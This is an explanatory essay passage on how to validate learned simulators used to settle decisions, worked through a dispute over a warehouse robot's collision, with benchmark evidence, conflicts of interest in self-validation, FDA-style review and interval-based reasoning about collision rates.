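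One objection is that their position is nearly a tautology, since a model meant for decisions should obviously be tested on decisions. They reply that the usual substitute tests can be misleading, and cite two benchmarks, WorldArena and RoboWM-Bench, in which the models that produced the best video were not reliably the most useful. *CivWorldBench* (2026) found something similar when language models acted as world models and advised an agent in a strategy game. Opus and Sol seemed to improve the agent's decisions more than Kimi did, although Kimi scored higher on ordinary forecasting. In one case the agent treated a conditional risk of losing a city as a certainty, and Opus's advice corrected the error and saved two cities. However, Sol's advice once led the agent to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the evidence comes from one strategy game with few advisers.

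Another objection is that full tests are impractical on real robots. Yu and colleagues accept this and propose a minimum: a few tabletop tasks restarted from matching positions with different actions, three to five policies of clearly different strength, and real runs of the plans the model rates highest. They admit the minimum provides much weaker evidence than the full tests.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. WorldEval's evidence concerns the ranking of fixed policies, which Yu and colleagues count among the stronger tests in use. Neither side claims to have shown that a learned simulator can predict what would have happened in a single past case. Yu and colleagues deliberately exclude such counterfactuals and test only the effects of imposed actions.

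### When the party under review supplies the simulator

The maker of the warehouse robot would benefit from a simulator that makes aisle B look dangerous. The supervisor isn't neutral either, because her employer may be liable if it chose the forklift rule.

Developers often validate their own simulators. The WorldEval team, for example, built the simulator, chose the tasks and ran the real trials. Yu and colleagues name four papers as examples of good evaluation, and Yu is an author of at least three. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason for other researchers to repeat the tests.

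FDA's process lets the manufacturer, an interested party, supply the model, plan the tests, produce the evidence and argue that the evidence is sufficient. FDA then reviews the argument. Agreeing the plan with FDA beforehand is part of the protection, because the manufacturer then can't quietly replace a failed test with an easier one. Carmakers and their suppliers also have to judge one another's simulations, and prostep ivip's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025) proposes a qualitative credibility level that they could use.

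The maker probably knows more than anybody else about the robot's brakes and sensors, so the supervisor shouldn't reject its simulator outright. She can test it on cases the maker hasn't seen, for example by filming twenty new drives, sending the maker only the starting positions, and asking for predictions before she reveals the results. Yu and colleagues recommend hidden tasks and unfamiliar policies for much the same reason. She should also ask how many versions of the simulated forklift driver the maker tried. If it tried ten and reported the one that collided most often, the 10% figure means little.

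An independent examiner also needs independent evidence. An outside firm that compared the maker's simulator with the same 5,000 trips would find a perfect match and could honestly certify the simulator, but that would not help settle the dispute about aisle B.

### Settling a question without an exact simulator

A simulated verdict can be more than an opinion even though no simulator is exact, because many disputes need much less than an exact answer. The supervisor only has to find out whether aisle B has a lower collision rate than aisle A, and an interval can be enough for that.

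Aisle A's collision rate is between about 1.4% and 2.7%, based on the 2,000 recorded trips. Suppose the warehouse clears everyone on foot out of aisle B and sends the robot past a working forklift 300 times without a collision. The 95% upper limit on aisle B's rate is then about 1%, so aisle B is safer, and this conclusion doesn't depend on an agreed model of forklift drivers. The main remaining doubt is whether the drivers were more careful than usual because they knew about the test.

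Refuting the maker's simulator would take far fewer drives. If the robot really collided on 10% of trips, the chance of 30 drives without a collision would be only about 4%. A maker confident in its simulator could publish such a test in advance and state which result would prove the simulator wrong, so that the other side would know what evidence to look for.

The 300 drives show which aisle robots should use in future. They are weaker evidence about whether aisle B would have spared this worker. About 2% of trips go wrong in aisle A and at most 1% in aisle B, so up to half of the trips that go wrong in aisle A might have gone wrong in aisle B too. That could happen if worn brakes caused most of the collisions in both aisles. A mechanic could rule out that explanation by finding this robot's brakes in good order, whereas someone relying on a better simulator might never have considered it.

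Agreement between simulators can also settle a case, especially if they differ on the disputed assumption. Suppose better footage shows that the forklift was 40 metres from the stretch of aisle B that the robot would have used. The robot would have left that stretch after 6 seconds, and the forklift needs 10 seconds to get there at its top speed of 4 metres per second. Both simulators now show no collision with the forklift, because it no longer matters whether the driver gives way. The answer would be the same if the footage were wrong by 10 metres. The answer could still be wrong if both simulators used the same out-of-date floor plan and somebody had since put a rack in the robot's way.
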